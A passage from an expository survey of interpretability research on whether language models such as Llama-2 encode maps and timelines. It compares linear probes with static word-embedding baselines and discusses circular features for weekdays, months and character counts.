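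Abdi, Hermosillo Valadez and Yerebakan (2024), in *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models*, applied the method to the human body, probing Llama-2 for the positions of 117 anatomical landmarks in a standard body atlas. In the largest model, the average error, in units of the atlas's coordinate system, was 6.9 for the linear probe, 7.3 for the non-linear probe, and 20.7 for a simple baseline that copied the position of the landmark with the most similar name. The test set contained 30% of the landmarks, so each average is based on only about 35 items. The scores levelled off about 20% of the way through the layers, much earlier than for places.

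The broadest replication on newer models is Wu, Zhao and Chen's *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). They probed 17 open models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen3 series from 2025. R² for latitude and longitude was between about 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and close to zero when they shuffled the labels. They tested four reported parallels between language models and brains, and only the geographic map held consistently in all 17 models.

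The scores are much lower than Gurnee and Tegmark's, but the test was very different. It used only 45 cities, so each probe had to fit thousands of weights from 36 cities. The small sample probably also explains why the scores show no trend with model size. Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, while Qwen2.5-72B, over a hundred times larger, reached 0.58 and 0.45.

Having so few cities may make the result more informative in one respect, because many of the test cities probably came from countries with no city in the training set. A probe that relied on country features alone would have failed on those cities, so the test worked partly as a block holdout. Features for continents and regions could still have produced these scores, as they could in the original study.

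Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for temporal and geographic order in text vectors without using regression. They used commercial models from OpenAI, Google and others that return a single vector for a whole text and whose internal activations are private. To find a direction for time, they took a few of the earliest and latest texts in a collection, subtracted the vectors of one group from those of the other, and added up the differences. They then ranked all the texts by how closely their vectors pointed in this direction. For American presidential addresses from 1988 to 2019, the ranking largely followed the true order, and a similar method recovered some geographic order.

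A direction built from a handful of examples can memorise far less than a probe with thousands of fitted weights. But a presidential address is thousands of words long and can mention dates, wars and people from its own year, whereas Llama-2 was given only a name. The ranking shows that these vectors preserve information about when a text was written, but it is weaker evidence that the models had already learned the dates of things.

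## Could word associations alone explain the result?

In English text, "Oslo" tends to appear near words like "fjord", "krone" and "Norwegian". "Bergen" appears near many of the same words, while "Cairo" doesn't. If such associations are enough to place cities on a map, a probe's success on Llama-2 is weaker evidence that the network has learned anything about geography beyond which words go together. Training a probe on static embeddings tests this, because these fixed word vectors contain only information about word associations.

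### How word counts become vectors

Count how often each pair of words occurs close together in the text. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of all such pairs that consists of words $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the shares of the two words on their own. Their pointwise mutual information is

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

This value is zero if the words occur together as often as expected by chance. Suppose "Oslo" makes up one word in 10,000 and "fjord" one in 100,000. By chance, they would then make up one pair in a billion. If they actually make up 50 pairs in a billion, the value is $\log 50$, or about 3.9.

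For a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the table of these values has 625 million entries. An embedding compresses it into a few hundred numbers per word, in such a way that the dot product of two words' vectors comes close to their entry in the table. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a formula for the result. They split a close variant of the table into patterns across the vocabulary. If $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the value of pattern $\mu$ for word $i$, and $\Lambda_\mu$ is the pattern's strength, then the word's vector has the entries

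$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\Lambda_\mu|},$$

and an embedding with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ strongest patterns. Word2Vec, one of the best-known embeddings, reaches roughly the same vectors by gradual training.

Words with similar rows in the table get similar vectors. "Oslo" and "Bergen" would have similar vectors even if no sentence mentioned both, because both rows have high values for "fjord" and "krone". The names of people who lived at the same time would also have similar vectors, since texts about those people mention the same wars, rulers and institutions.

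### Maps made from text before Llama-2

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, applied latent semantic analysis, an early embedding method, to newspaper texts to get a similarity score for each pair of the 50 largest cities in the United States. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The cities' positions on the plane correlated with their longitudes and latitudes.

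Multidimensional scaling doesn't use the true coordinates, so its arrangement can't have come from the labels, whereas a probe's can. For the same reason, it gives only relative positions. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti, 2022) notes that such a map can't be told apart from one with north and south reversed. The positions were also inaccurate, as Recchia (2014) noted before trying to replicate and improve them.

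In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) fitted what was in effect a linear probe, using 124 cities for training and 316 for testing. Their ridge regression predicted each city's position as a point in three-dimensional space, which they then moved to the surface of the globe. This avoids the jump in longitude from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific. The best embedding, again from latent semantic analysis, had an average error of 1,437 km and a median of 1,159 km, compared with an average of 10,007 km for random placement. Most of the largest errors were for cities that share a name with someone or something more famous, such as Kobe (Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck, North Dakota (Otto von Bismarck).

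The closest forerunner of the space and time study is *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), which probed Word2Vec, a static embedding, and five small language models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. For cities, a linear probe on Word2Vec had 50% less error than the same probe trained on shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 36% for GPT-2, 45% for the smaller BERT model and 56% for the larger one, which did best. With a non-linear probe, Word2Vec beat all five language models. Average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, and Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models' geographic knowledge was limited. They used the same regularization penalty for every model without tuning it, so the ranking is only rough.

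Gurnee and Tegmark knew this work. They answered that the older studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, and that Liétard and colleagues had many more cities but used models with at most 345 million parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark call that 500 times smaller than the largest Llama-2, though the ratio is about 200. Both answers are reasonable explanations of why Llama-2 does better. But Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test a static embedding on the same 39,585 places, so their answers don't show how much of Llama-2's score one would reach.

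### The same names without a network

The psychologist Elan Barenholtz tested this in *World Properties without World Models*, using the world places and the historical figures. He kept the original split into training and test items and the same type of probe, but replaced each activation with the average of the vectors for the words in the name. "Blanche of Castile" becomes the average of "Blanche", "of" and "Castile", regardless of their order.

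Three standard embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, gave R² of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 for coordinates and 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. The published scores for the smallest Llama-2 model are 0.88 and 0.79, and Barenholtz got 0.87 and 0.78 when he repeated the measurement. (For the first version of the paper, MPCR Lab's *New Paper* gives static-embedding scores of 0.71 to 0.87. The current version drops an analysis of 272 cities.)

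Averaged word vectors are a poor record of what people write about a place. They mix all uses of each word, so the vector for "Kobe" covers both the basketball player and the city. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. Training fits this vector to the words around links to the article and to the other articles it shares links with. These vectors are still static, but each belongs to one particular place or person. The table covers only test items with such a vector, 5,984 places and 4,707 people.

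| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
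| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B. For places, they match Pythia-2.8B on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions weigh heavily, and Pythia must put a minority of places much further from their true positions than the entity vectors do. Whether static vectors match a language model on geography therefore depends on the measure, and their median error is far larger than Llama-2's.

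The network's layers clearly improve the probe's predictions. Before the first layer, Llama-2 has only its own static vectors, one per token. Averaged over the tokens of a name, these give R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as the other static embeddings. By layer 24 the scores are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78. The width of the activations explains little of the improvement, since the scores are still 0.86, 0.87 and 0.76 after the activations are compressed to 300 dimensions, the size of the other static embeddings. Results with the entity vectors suggest that much of the improvement comes from identifying which place or person the name refers to and recalling what is associated with it.

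Barenholtz also looked for words that could explain the static result. The name vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", those of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and those of southern places to "mozambican" and "dengue". Closeness to an individual word had a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude.

Barenholtz made the same comparison for two claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported in 2026 that a direction in the activations of 25 models separates descriptions of pain from matched controls. They measured the separation by AUC, the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control. The models reached 0.91 to 1.00 and a keyword baseline only 0.73, so reviewers had concluded that vocabulary did not explain the separation. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors reached 0.85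 to 0.88. These vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71 when separating pain from intense positive experiences, whereas the direction separated the two in every language model.

The other claim came from Sofroniew and colleagues, who had found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. On similar stories written by another model, static vectors identified the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story about grief can leave out the word "grief" and still contain related words such as "funeral".

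### Sorting into countries and ordering within them

Barenholtz tested whether Llama-2 improves on the static vectors mostly by getting more places into the right country, or also by arranging them better within it. He first scored a predictor that is given each place's country and outputs the average position of the training places there. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe's, so country membership alone could account for all of Llama-2's score.

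To measure how places are arranged within countries, he subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true values, then correlated what was left.

| Town | True latitude | Prediction | True, minus country average | Predicted, minus country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | 70 | 67 | +5 | +2 |
| Oslo | 60 | 63 | −5 | −2 |
| Paris | 49 | 45 | +3 | −1 |
| Marseille | 43 | 47 | −3 | +1 |

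R² over the four towns is 0.88. The probe puts the Norwegian towns in the right order and the French towns in the wrong order, and the correlation between the last two columns is 0.54. A predictor that used only the country would give both towns in each country the same latitude, and Barenholtz counts the correlation for such a predictor as 0.

Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude on this measure. Pythia scored 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, no set of vectors was much use for putting people in the right order, with a correlation of 0.12 for Llama-2 and 0.05 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations would also improve.

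For dates, these numbers support less than that. A century is narrow compared with the probe's errors, so even a smooth timeline would give a low correlation inside it. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose the errors are equally large everywhere and independent from one item to the next. If a share $w$ of the label's variance lies within groups, the within-group correlation should be about

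$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 w}{R^2 w + 1 - R^2}}.$$

Barenholtz gives the shares between groups, from which $w$ is 0.004 for centuries and 0.04 for latitude within countries.

| Vectors | Within centuries, measured | Within centuries, expected | Latitude within countries, measured | Latitude within countries, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
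| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

For dates, the measured values are almost exactly what a smooth but inaccurate timeline would produce, so they are not evidence of sorting by century. For places, the values are clearly lower than a smooth map with the same R² would produce, so the probes seem to recover countries better than positions within them. This holds for both the static vectors and the language models.

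In a further test, Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that place's true country. R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, even though averaging removes all differences within a country. R² would also rise for a smooth map with independent errors, because averaging over many places cancels their errors. The result therefore can't distinguish such a map from country-level information alone.

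### Removing the country from the activations

Barenholtz then removed country membership from the activations. He fitted a linear map from yes-or-no country labels to the activations and subtracted its predictions, which amounts to subtracting each country's average activation. This eliminated a fifth to a quarter of the variance. A new probe on what was left had an R² of 0.01 or less for both coordinates.

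We can't conclude much from that drop, because subtracting the country averages removes every difference between countries, including any that a true north–south coordinate would produce. Only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so even a perfect map would fall to an R² of 0.04 after the subtraction.

The correlation between the new probe's predictions and the true coordinates within each country is more informative. It is 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2, and 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia. These correlations are higher than before the removal because the original probe's weights mainly fit differences between countries, which made up nearly all the variance, while the new probe's weights fit only differences within countries. (A correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of the 4% of variance that lies within countries, which agrees with an R² of 0.01.) So the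 activations contain a fair amount of information about where in a country a place lies, and a single set of weights can extract it for many countries at once.

This rules out a layer that has only country features. It doesn't show that the layer has a continuous coordinate, because features such as "in Bavaria" or "in Texas" would also let a probe order places within Germany and the United States. Many names in the dataset include a state or province.

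Part of this finer information is also in static vectors. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that the remaining GloVe structure could linearly predict, the two correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Without the country step, removing the part that static vectors predict lowered R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, though that part made up a third or less of the variance. Adding the GloVe vectors to the activations improved R² by at most 0.01, so Llama-2's activations already contain what a linear probe can use in those vectors for this task.

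### Leaving out whole continents

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes performed fairly well on countries that were missing from the probes' training data. Barenholtz left out one of five continents at a time when testing places, and one of five periods when testing people, with each period containing the same number of deaths. The table gives R² calculated over all the predictions for the left-out groups.

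| Label | GloVe | Word2Vec | Entity vectors | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.03 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Longitude | −0.89 | −0.94 | −0.68 | −0.74 | −0.64 |
| Year of death | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

With random splits, Llama-2's R² is 0.89 for both coordinates. The negative scores mean that predicting the average position of all places would have been better. (A probe that had learned nothing would also score below zero, because leaving out a continent moves the training average away from it.)

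The two sets of results are compatible. When one country is left out of the training data, its neighbours are still there, but when all of Europe is left out, the nearest training places are in North Africa and western Asia. The measures also differ. A probe that puts a country in the right direction but at the wrong distance can still have a fairly low proximity error, whereas R² counts the full squared distance.

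The probe also has to extrapolate in longitude when its training data leaves out the Americas, because nearly all other places lie further east. In that test, Llama-2's median longitude error for places in the Americas was 152°. With an error of that size, the probe would put a place on Chicago's meridian at roughly Pakistan's longitude.

The median error for American latitudes was 27°, compared with 3° for all places under random splits. Extrapolation can't explain this, because the other continents cover almost the whole north–south range of the Americas. If Llama-2 had one north–south direction for the whole world, and the probe had found it, the error should have been much smaller. The probe may have missed such a direction because it relied on features that correlate with latitude only on the other continents. But the simplest explanation of both experiments is that Llama-2 has either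 overlapping regional features or the mesh that Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured. Either would help the probe place a missing country much more than a missing continent.

The results for time were different. When the probe on Llama-2 was trained without anyone who died between 1600 and 1814, its median error for those people was 97 years, no worse than its 101 years for everyone under random splits. For the GloVe probe, the two figures were 183 and 174 years. Both probes thus handled a two-century gap in the middle of the timeline with little or no loss of accuracy. Errors were much larger at the ends of the timeline, where the Llama-2 probe had a median error of 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest.

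### Why word statistics would contain a map

The baselines show that word associations carry a good deal of geographic information, but they don't explain why a linear probe can read it. Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation that assumes a symmetry, in which how often two places or years occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them. For example, 1850 and 1860 would be as strongly associated as 1750 and 1760. They found that this describes years in Wikipedia well, with the association falling off roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

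Under this symmetry, the patterns that make up the embedding are waves. One dimension of the vectors rises and falls slowly along the timeline, another faster, and so on, and the slow waves are the strongest. No dimension is the year itself, but a weighted sum of waves can come close to it. For a coordinate $x$ that runs from −1 to 1 around a closed loop, the standard Fourier series is

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right).$$

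The first wave gives an R² of 0.61, the first two 0.76 and the first three 0.83. A loop is a hard case because $x$ has to jump from 1 back to −1 somewhere. On a timeline with two ends, the slowest wave can rise from one end to the other, and if the association fades slowly enough, that wave alone gives an R² of about 0.99.

Karkada and colleagues prove that the best probe's squared error falls roughly as $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of principal components and $D$ is the number of dimensions of the quantity being predicted. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many components for time ($D = 1$) and four times as many for a map ($D = 2$). The first components are the slow waves, so a probe gets the broad layout from a few components and needs many more for local detail. This would account for the blurred maps that Barenholtz got from static vectors.

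They computed the patterns numerically for the 48 contiguous American states, which are not evenly spaced, using a model in which only the distance between states' centres matters. The strongest patterns resembled those in word embeddings and in the activations of a language model, though the agreement is qualitative. On a world map, nationality should matter as well as distance, because two towns in the same country share a government and usually a language. Liétard and colleagues found that pairs of cities in the same country had an average similarity of 0.51 in Word2Vec, against 0.24 for pairs in different countries, but cities in the same country are also closer together.

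The geometry doesn't depend on texts that mention two places or dates together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between names of months from the Wikipedia statistics and still recovered the months in the right order. Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" the other way round. Suppose each word $i$ has its own time of year $t_i$ and is more common in texts about that time:

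$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr),$$

where $g$ peaks at zero and averages out to zero over the year. If two words are independent once the time of year is fixed, averaging over $t$ gives

$$P(i, j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr),$$

where $K$ depends only on the interval between the words' times. So the symmetry follows from the fact that a single hidden quantity affects many words. With thousands of such words, deleting the entries for twelve months barely changes the strongest patterns. The same argument would apply to places, with words for crops, languages and weather in the role of "ski".

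The proofs cover only static embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues describe the effect of context as a gap in the theory. The proofs also show that a good linear probe exists, but they don't show that fitting a probe on four continents would find it.

### Is it still a map if it comes from word statistics?

Marcus objected in 2023 that correlating the positions of cities with what people write about them is no substitute for a map. He wrote that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin appear in sentences about Texas. He cited the 2009 and 2017 studies and doubted that language models did any better than their older techniques. Barenholtz's results support his point that a large language model is not needed, since static vectors recover much of the geography. But they count against his doubt that language models do better, because Llama-2-7B's median error is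 less than a third of the entity vectors'.

Marcus also emphasized the North American cities that appear in the Atlantic on Gurnee and Tegmark's map. These errors are weak evidence about the model, because a regression with an R² of 0.9 pulls its predictions, on average, about a tenth of the way towards the middle of the training data. If that middle is near the Greenwich meridian, New York moves from 74°W to about 67°W, which is in the sea. This would happen even if the activations contained the correct longitude plus some noise.

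His main objection is that a correlation is not yet a model, because a system has a model only if it can draw conclusions from it. He quotes a test proposed by his colleague Ernest Davis, which takes a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic, asks the language model how far it is from a correctly placed city, and checks whether the answer reflects the wrong position. Davis bet that it would not. Neither a high R² nor a static baseline can show whether the language model uses the positions that the probe finds.

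Even if all of Barenholtz's numbers are right, a structure learned from word statistics may represent the world. Karkada and colleagues attribute the shape of these statistics to something outside the text, such as the time of year, that affects which words people use. An embedding that recovers this hidden quantity has learned about more than individual word pairs. They describe this as a form of perceptual grounding, for example when a model trained only on text arranges colours in a wheel. Similarly, someone who worked out the positions of towns from railway timetables would have a map, though they had only seen timetables. On this view, Gurnee and Tegmark are wrong to treat superficial statistics and coherent representations as alternatives, and the success of static embeddings could mean that they contain a crude map too.

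The reply convincingly answers the claim that anything learned from co-occurrence must be superficial. It gives less support to the stronger claims about world models, because a table of word counts can meet the standard it sets. It also works best where the structure is smooth, and the failure on missing continents suggests that the map in these vectors is at best a patchwork.

Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy and generalisation to new items can't distinguish a world model from associations in the text. He does not claim that language models lack world models. He says researchers should report a static baseline with every probe, and he asks for tests where the words point to the wrong answer, such as places that aren't where their names suggest.

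Barenholtz's study has limits that could bias the comparison in either direction. The largest model he tested has 7 billion parameters, and bigger ones may do better within countries or on missing continents. The entity vectors have an advantage because each is already tied to the right place, while Llama-2 has to infer the place from its name. They were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the list of places. Places with an entity vector are easier for every method. For example, Llama-2's R² for latitude is 0.89 on those places and 0.70 on the rest. On the other hand, averaging the words of a name ignores their order, so the word-level scores probably understate what associations can do. Barenholtz altered only saved activations and did not change any while the model was running to see how its output changed, so his results don't show whether Llama-2 uses the positions that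 a probe can read.

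## What does a linear probe miss when a quantity is stored as a curve?

The probes for place and date in the last two sections all predicted a latitude, a longitude or a year. As the place or date changes, the activations may move along a curve, or over a curved sheet, that spans several dimensions, rather than along a single direction. A linear probe for the raw number then reads only one of the many functions of the quantity that the layer makes linearly available. For example, among the waves that Karkada and colleagues derived from word counts, the two strongest for the months of the year are a sine and a cosine, so the months lie roughly on a circle.

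### An angle on a circle

Suppose two dimensions of a layer hold $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where the angle $\theta$ is evenly spread from −180° to 180°. In radians, $\theta$ runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, with a mean of 0 and a variance of $\pi^2/3$. The cosine doesn't help a linear probe to predict $\theta$, because it has the same value for $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The best weight for the sine is the average of $\theta\sin\theta$, which is 1, divided by the average of $\sin^2\theta$, which is ½. The probe therefore predicts $2\sin\theta$. This has a variance of 2, so

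$$R^2 = \frac{2}{\pi^2/3} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61.$$

In degrees, the prediction is about $115\sin\theta$.

| True angle | Cosine | Sine | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 20° |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 81° |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 115° |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | 81° |
| 170° | −0.98 | 0.17 | 20° |

The probe for the angle gives the same answer for 10° and 170°, although their cosines are close to 1 and −1. Separate probes for the sine and the cosine would each reach an R² of 1, and simple trigonometry would recover the exact angle from their outputs. The angle probe does badly because its label jumps by 360° between 180° and −180°, where the activations change smoothly.

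This doesn't contradict anything in the earlier account of linear availability. The score of 0.61 is correct for the angle, since no weighted sum of the activations gives it, and a neuron in the next layer couldn't get it in one step either. But the sine and cosine are linearly available, and so is every weighted sum of them, including

$$\cos(\theta - \theta_0) = \cos\theta_0\cos\theta + \sin\theta_0\sin\theta.$$

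A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(\cos(\theta - 140°) - 0.87)$ is active only within about 30° of 140°, which is Tokyo's longitude. If the layer held the angle along a straight line, a single neuron could respond only to everything on one side of a threshold. The circle makes some functions linearly available that a line doesn't. A curve also fits the formula for linear representation, except that one quantity $z$ now contributes several terms to the activation:

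$$h = f_1(z)\,u_1 + f_2(z)\,u_2 + \dots + \text{(everything else)}.$$

On the circle, $f_1$ is the cosine, $f_2$ is the sine, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their representation vectors.

For longitude, the loss would be smaller than the calculation suggests, because the jump from 180° to −180° is in the middle of the Pacific, where there are few places. If places were spread evenly from 140°W to 140°E, with none in the remaining 80°, a linear probe on a layer that stored longitude purely as a circle would get an R² of 0.89. Llama-2-7B scored about the same, so we can't tell from the published scores whether it stores longitude as a line or a circle. Latitude covers only half a circle from pole to pole, and the same calculation gives an R² of 0.99.

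### Longitude and time in text embeddings

Feuerstein and colleagues looked for signs of a circle in commercial text embeddings. For a list of famous places, they built one direction from a few eastern and western examples. Positions along it had a correlation of 0.94 with true longitude. For latitude, the correlation was 0.80. By the calculation above, a correlation of 0.94 is compatible with either a circle or a line.

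Feuerstein and colleagues then split a list of well-known cities and towns into three stretches, from Manhattan east to Budapest, from Budapest to Tokyo, and from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The correlations with the true west-to-east order were 0.79, 0.70 and 0.93. The last stretch crosses the point where longitude jumps from 180° to −180°. If the vectors held longitude along a straight line from −180° to 180°, a direction pointing from Tokyo to Manhattan would put Los Angeles beyond Manhattan and reverse the order of the North American cities. The high correlation is evidence against a straight line. It is weaker evidence for a circle, which would need a single plane that orders all three stretches at once. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may represent longitude as a circle, and they were still working on a test with a circular projection.

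For time, Feuerstein and colleagues used the world news in a major newspaper from May 2020 to October 2025, averaging the vectors of each day's articles. A direction built from early and late days ranked the days between them well. It didn't reliably rank days before or after them, and directions built from days close to the target period worked better than ones built from further away. A curve would have this effect, because the direction along one stretch differs from the direction along the next. But the subjects in the news also change, and a direction from "lockdown" to "vaccine" would be of little use for ordering days in 2025. Feuerstein and colleagues prefer the second explanation and conclude that they found a local ordering based on changing content.

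### Days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known circles in language models. It calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but the sine and cosine of a weekday's angle on the circle don't, because knowing either one narrows down the other.

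Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from the activations, then examining the activations that each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2, three of the groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues accept that each feature is linear in the sense that it lies in a small linear subspace, and they call it non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

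To test whether models use the circles for days and months, researchers asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, which is about chance.

For the intervention, they fitted a linear probe from the first five principal components to the cosine and sine of the day's position in the week. They then moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly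 on the point's angle.

These results show that the model uses the circle to identify the starting day or month, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers instead. To work out six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the layer 18 activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. At the position where the model gives its answer, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the resulting day or month until layers 22 to 25. The addition still involves curves, because the model represents the sum as sines and cosines that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 units.

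### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Fitting a curve through the points for the seven days of the week doesn't show that the model uses the positions between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B and found little support for it.

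The test sentences combined 22 clock times with each of the seven days. Changing the clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Adding phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as changing the time did. Almost all the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same size along the separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours.

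Gupta and colleagues also moved the layer 2 activation around the circle in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as it would if the model had seven separate states. They note that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. The same may be true of places and dates. But any method that fits a smooth curve will return one even if the activations form separate clusters.

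### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) shows what a curve can do in a computation. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts their text must detect when the next word won't fit.

After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985, but its single direction does not reveal that the model stores the count as a curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. When they replaced the count with a different one within these six dimensions, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions substantially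 increased the model's errors only where the next token was a line break.

The extra dimensions matter when the model compares the count with the width of the line. An attention head makes this comparison with a dot product between a query, computed from the current position, and a key, computed from the previous line break. If the count $i$ and the width $k$ were each a single number, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$. That rises steadily with the count and has no peak near the end of the line. Now suppose instead that the count and the width are angles $\phi_i$ and $\phi_k$ on a circle, which is simpler than the real curve. The head's weights can rotate one circle by a fixed angle $\delta$, and the dot product becomes

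$$\cos(\phi_k - \phi_i - \delta).$$

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose attention scores are largest when the line width exceeds the character count by a set amount, whatever the width is. Before a head applies its weights, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

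A curve can also keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths. To keep 150 counts clearly apart on a straight line, the model would need some very long vectors, and the normalisation before each layer would remove much of the difference in length.

Gurnee and colleagues say they first tried to understand the mechanism with probing and interventions, starting with one-dimensional regression probes, but this went poorly. They made progress only after using a method similar to sparse autoencoders to identify which quantities to look for.

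### A probe that chooses its own target

If the best target isn't the raw number, a researcher could let the probe find it. Alexander Modell proposed a way of doing this, the Manifold Probe, in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. Let $z$ be the date of a work or the position of a place, and $x$ the activation for its name. An ordinary probe fixes the target and fits only the weights. The Manifold Probe fits both:

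$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\; \sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|^2 + \lambda_f J(f).$$

Here $f$ is a function of the date or place, built from many short pieces of smooth curve or surface, and $J(f)$ measures how sharply $f$ bends. Without further conditions, the best choice would be $f = 0$, which is easy to predict but carries no information about the date or place. The method therefore requires $f$ to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training items.

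The first solution is the function that a weighted sum of the activations can predict best, given the penalties. Each later solution is the next best function that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For the circle at the beginning of this section, the method would find a sine and a cosine, each with an R² of 1.

Each $w$ is a probe vector, so it doesn't show how the network stores the function. A second stage estimates the representation vectors by running the regression the other way, from the functions to the activations:

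$$\min_{u,\,c}\; \sum_i \|x_i - u f_k(z_i) - c\|^2.$$

The fitted curve or surface is then $\hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots$, which gives a point in activation space for every date or place $z$.

The theory behind the second stage assumes that the date is independent of everything else in the activation. The release dates don't quite meet this condition, because the mix of songs, films and books changes over the decades. The estimated vectors may therefore partly reflect the difference between a book and a song, as well as differences in date.

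### Decades and states in Llama-2

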